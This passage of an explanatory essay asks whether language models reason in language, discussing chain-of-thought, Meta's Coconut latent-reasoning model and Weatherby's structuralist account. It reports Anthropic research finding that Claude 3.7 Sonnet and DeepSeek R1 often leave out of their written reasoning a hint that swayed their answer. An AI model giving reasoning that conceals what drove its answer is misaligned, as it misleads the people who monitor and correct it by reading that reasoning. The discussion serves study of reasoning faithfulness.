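The models that prove theorems usually write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. During training, a program rewards them when the final answer is correct, which strengthens whatever kinds of writing led to it. This looks like a machine version of McCarthy's speculation. The model uses the words it has already written to produce more, and it solves problems that it can't solve if it has to answer at once.

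Another explanation is that writing out the steps lets a transformer do more calculation. A transformer performs a fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. To multiply 47 by 86 in one step, it has to fit the whole calculation into that limit. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add them. On this explanation, the text works like the paper a person uses for the same sum, and its usefulness doesn't show that the model thinks in language.

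A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, which suggests that the text is not the whole of its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the text gave other reasons for the answer.

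Something other than the written argument must have affected those answers. But a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so the text it writes need not affect the answer. In a long proof, the later steps depend on the earlier ones, and a model that didn't use its own text would have to redo all the earlier steps while computing a single word. Chen's result shows that the written reasoning can be incomplete, but not that models could prove hard theorems without it.

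### Reasoning without words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, released by Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta in December 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025, describes Coconut, a model that reasons without putting its intermediate steps into words. A language model normally turns its internal activity, a long list of numbers, into one word and then reads that word as its next input. Coconut instead feeds the list of numbers straight back in, several times, before it starts writing its answer.

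They trained versions of GPT-2 on school mathematics problems and on two sets of logic puzzles about made-up categories, such as whether every wumpus is a yumpus. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Answer only | Written reasoning | Wordless reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Simpler logic puzzles | 93.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Logic puzzles with many false trails | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 |

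Wordless reasoning was worse than written reasoning at mathematics but much better at the hardest puzzles, where the model has to find a route through a web of categories in which many paths lead nowhere. A written step commits the model to one path, while the list of numbers used in wordless reasoning can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can drop the bad ones later.

So a language model can reason, to some extent, without words, and nothing in the design requires the lists of numbers to have separable parts like Fodor's symbols. GPT-2 is small and old, however, and the models that prove hard theorems still mostly write their reasoning out. Coconut also learned from written solutions, whose steps Hao and colleagues replaced with wordless ones a few at a time. Without that gradual training, the advantage largely disappeared. The model learned to reason from language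 and then reasoned without words, which is close to what Lupyan and colleagues propose for people.

### Language without a mind

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of literature and digital theory at New York University, thinks it is a mistake to search for thought behind the words. In *Language Machines* (2025), he argues that language models show linguistic structure working without a mind. He draws on Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of structural linguistics, who held that a word's value comes from its relations to the other words of the language. The English "sheep", for example, has a different value from the French "mouton" because English also has "mutton" for the meat. A language model calculates with an enormous number of such relations and therefore, according to Weatherby, produces real language without meaning anything by it.

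He therefore disagrees with both sides of the usual argument. He denies that fluent text shows a machine is intelligent. He also rejects "remainder humanism", his term for the habit of defining humanity as whatever machines can't yet do, and with it the idea that a model's sentences are fake because they are produced without understanding.

Weatherby is right that fluent, well-structured text is no longer good evidence of a mind like ours. Harris, too, had described structure without referring to speakers. But the models learned the relations between words from text people wrote, so minds helped produce the structure. Weatherby's account also explains how a model writes a fluent letter better than it explains how a model writes a new proof. A proof has to be correct as well as well formed, and a model can't reliably get from one correct step to the next just by writing the kind of sentence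 mathematicians write. Either the relations between words carry much more of human reasoning than Saussure imagined, or training has given the models something besides language.
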